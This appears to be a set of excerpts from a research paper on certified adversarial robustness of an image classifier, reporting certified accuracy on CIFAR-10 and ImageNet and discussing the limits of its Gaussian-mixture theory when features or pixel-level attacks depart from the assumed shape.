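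On CIFAR-10, the classifier has a standard accuracy of 90.1%. Its certified accuracy is the share of images that it classifies correctly and whose calculated safe distance is at least as large as the allowed change. This is 78.2% for ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5 and 40.5% for changes of up to 1, while the best earlier methods in the comparison reached 60.2% and 39.5%. On ImageNet, its certified accuracy for changes of up to 1 is 45.7%, well below the 67.0% of a much slower method based on diffusion models. The certificates are not strict guarantees, because they rely on an estimate of how much the network stretches small changes.

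The theory works only for small departures from the Gaussian shape. If the true features differ from the fitted mixture by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of κ, certified accuracy can fall by up to √(κ/2). This divergence measures how badly one distribution approximates another. A divergence of 0.02 allows a loss of up to 10 percentage points. The test for skewness and tails does not measure this divergence.

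The extra layers also favour the case in which the Gaussian theory predicts no conflict between accuracy and robustness, where balanced classes have equal spherical noise and the attacker makes ℓ2 changes to the features. But a real attacker changes pixels, and the network may stretch some pixel changes far more than others. The possible feature changes then no longer form a sphere, and the mismatch between noise and attack that causes trade-offs in Gaussian mixtures can return.
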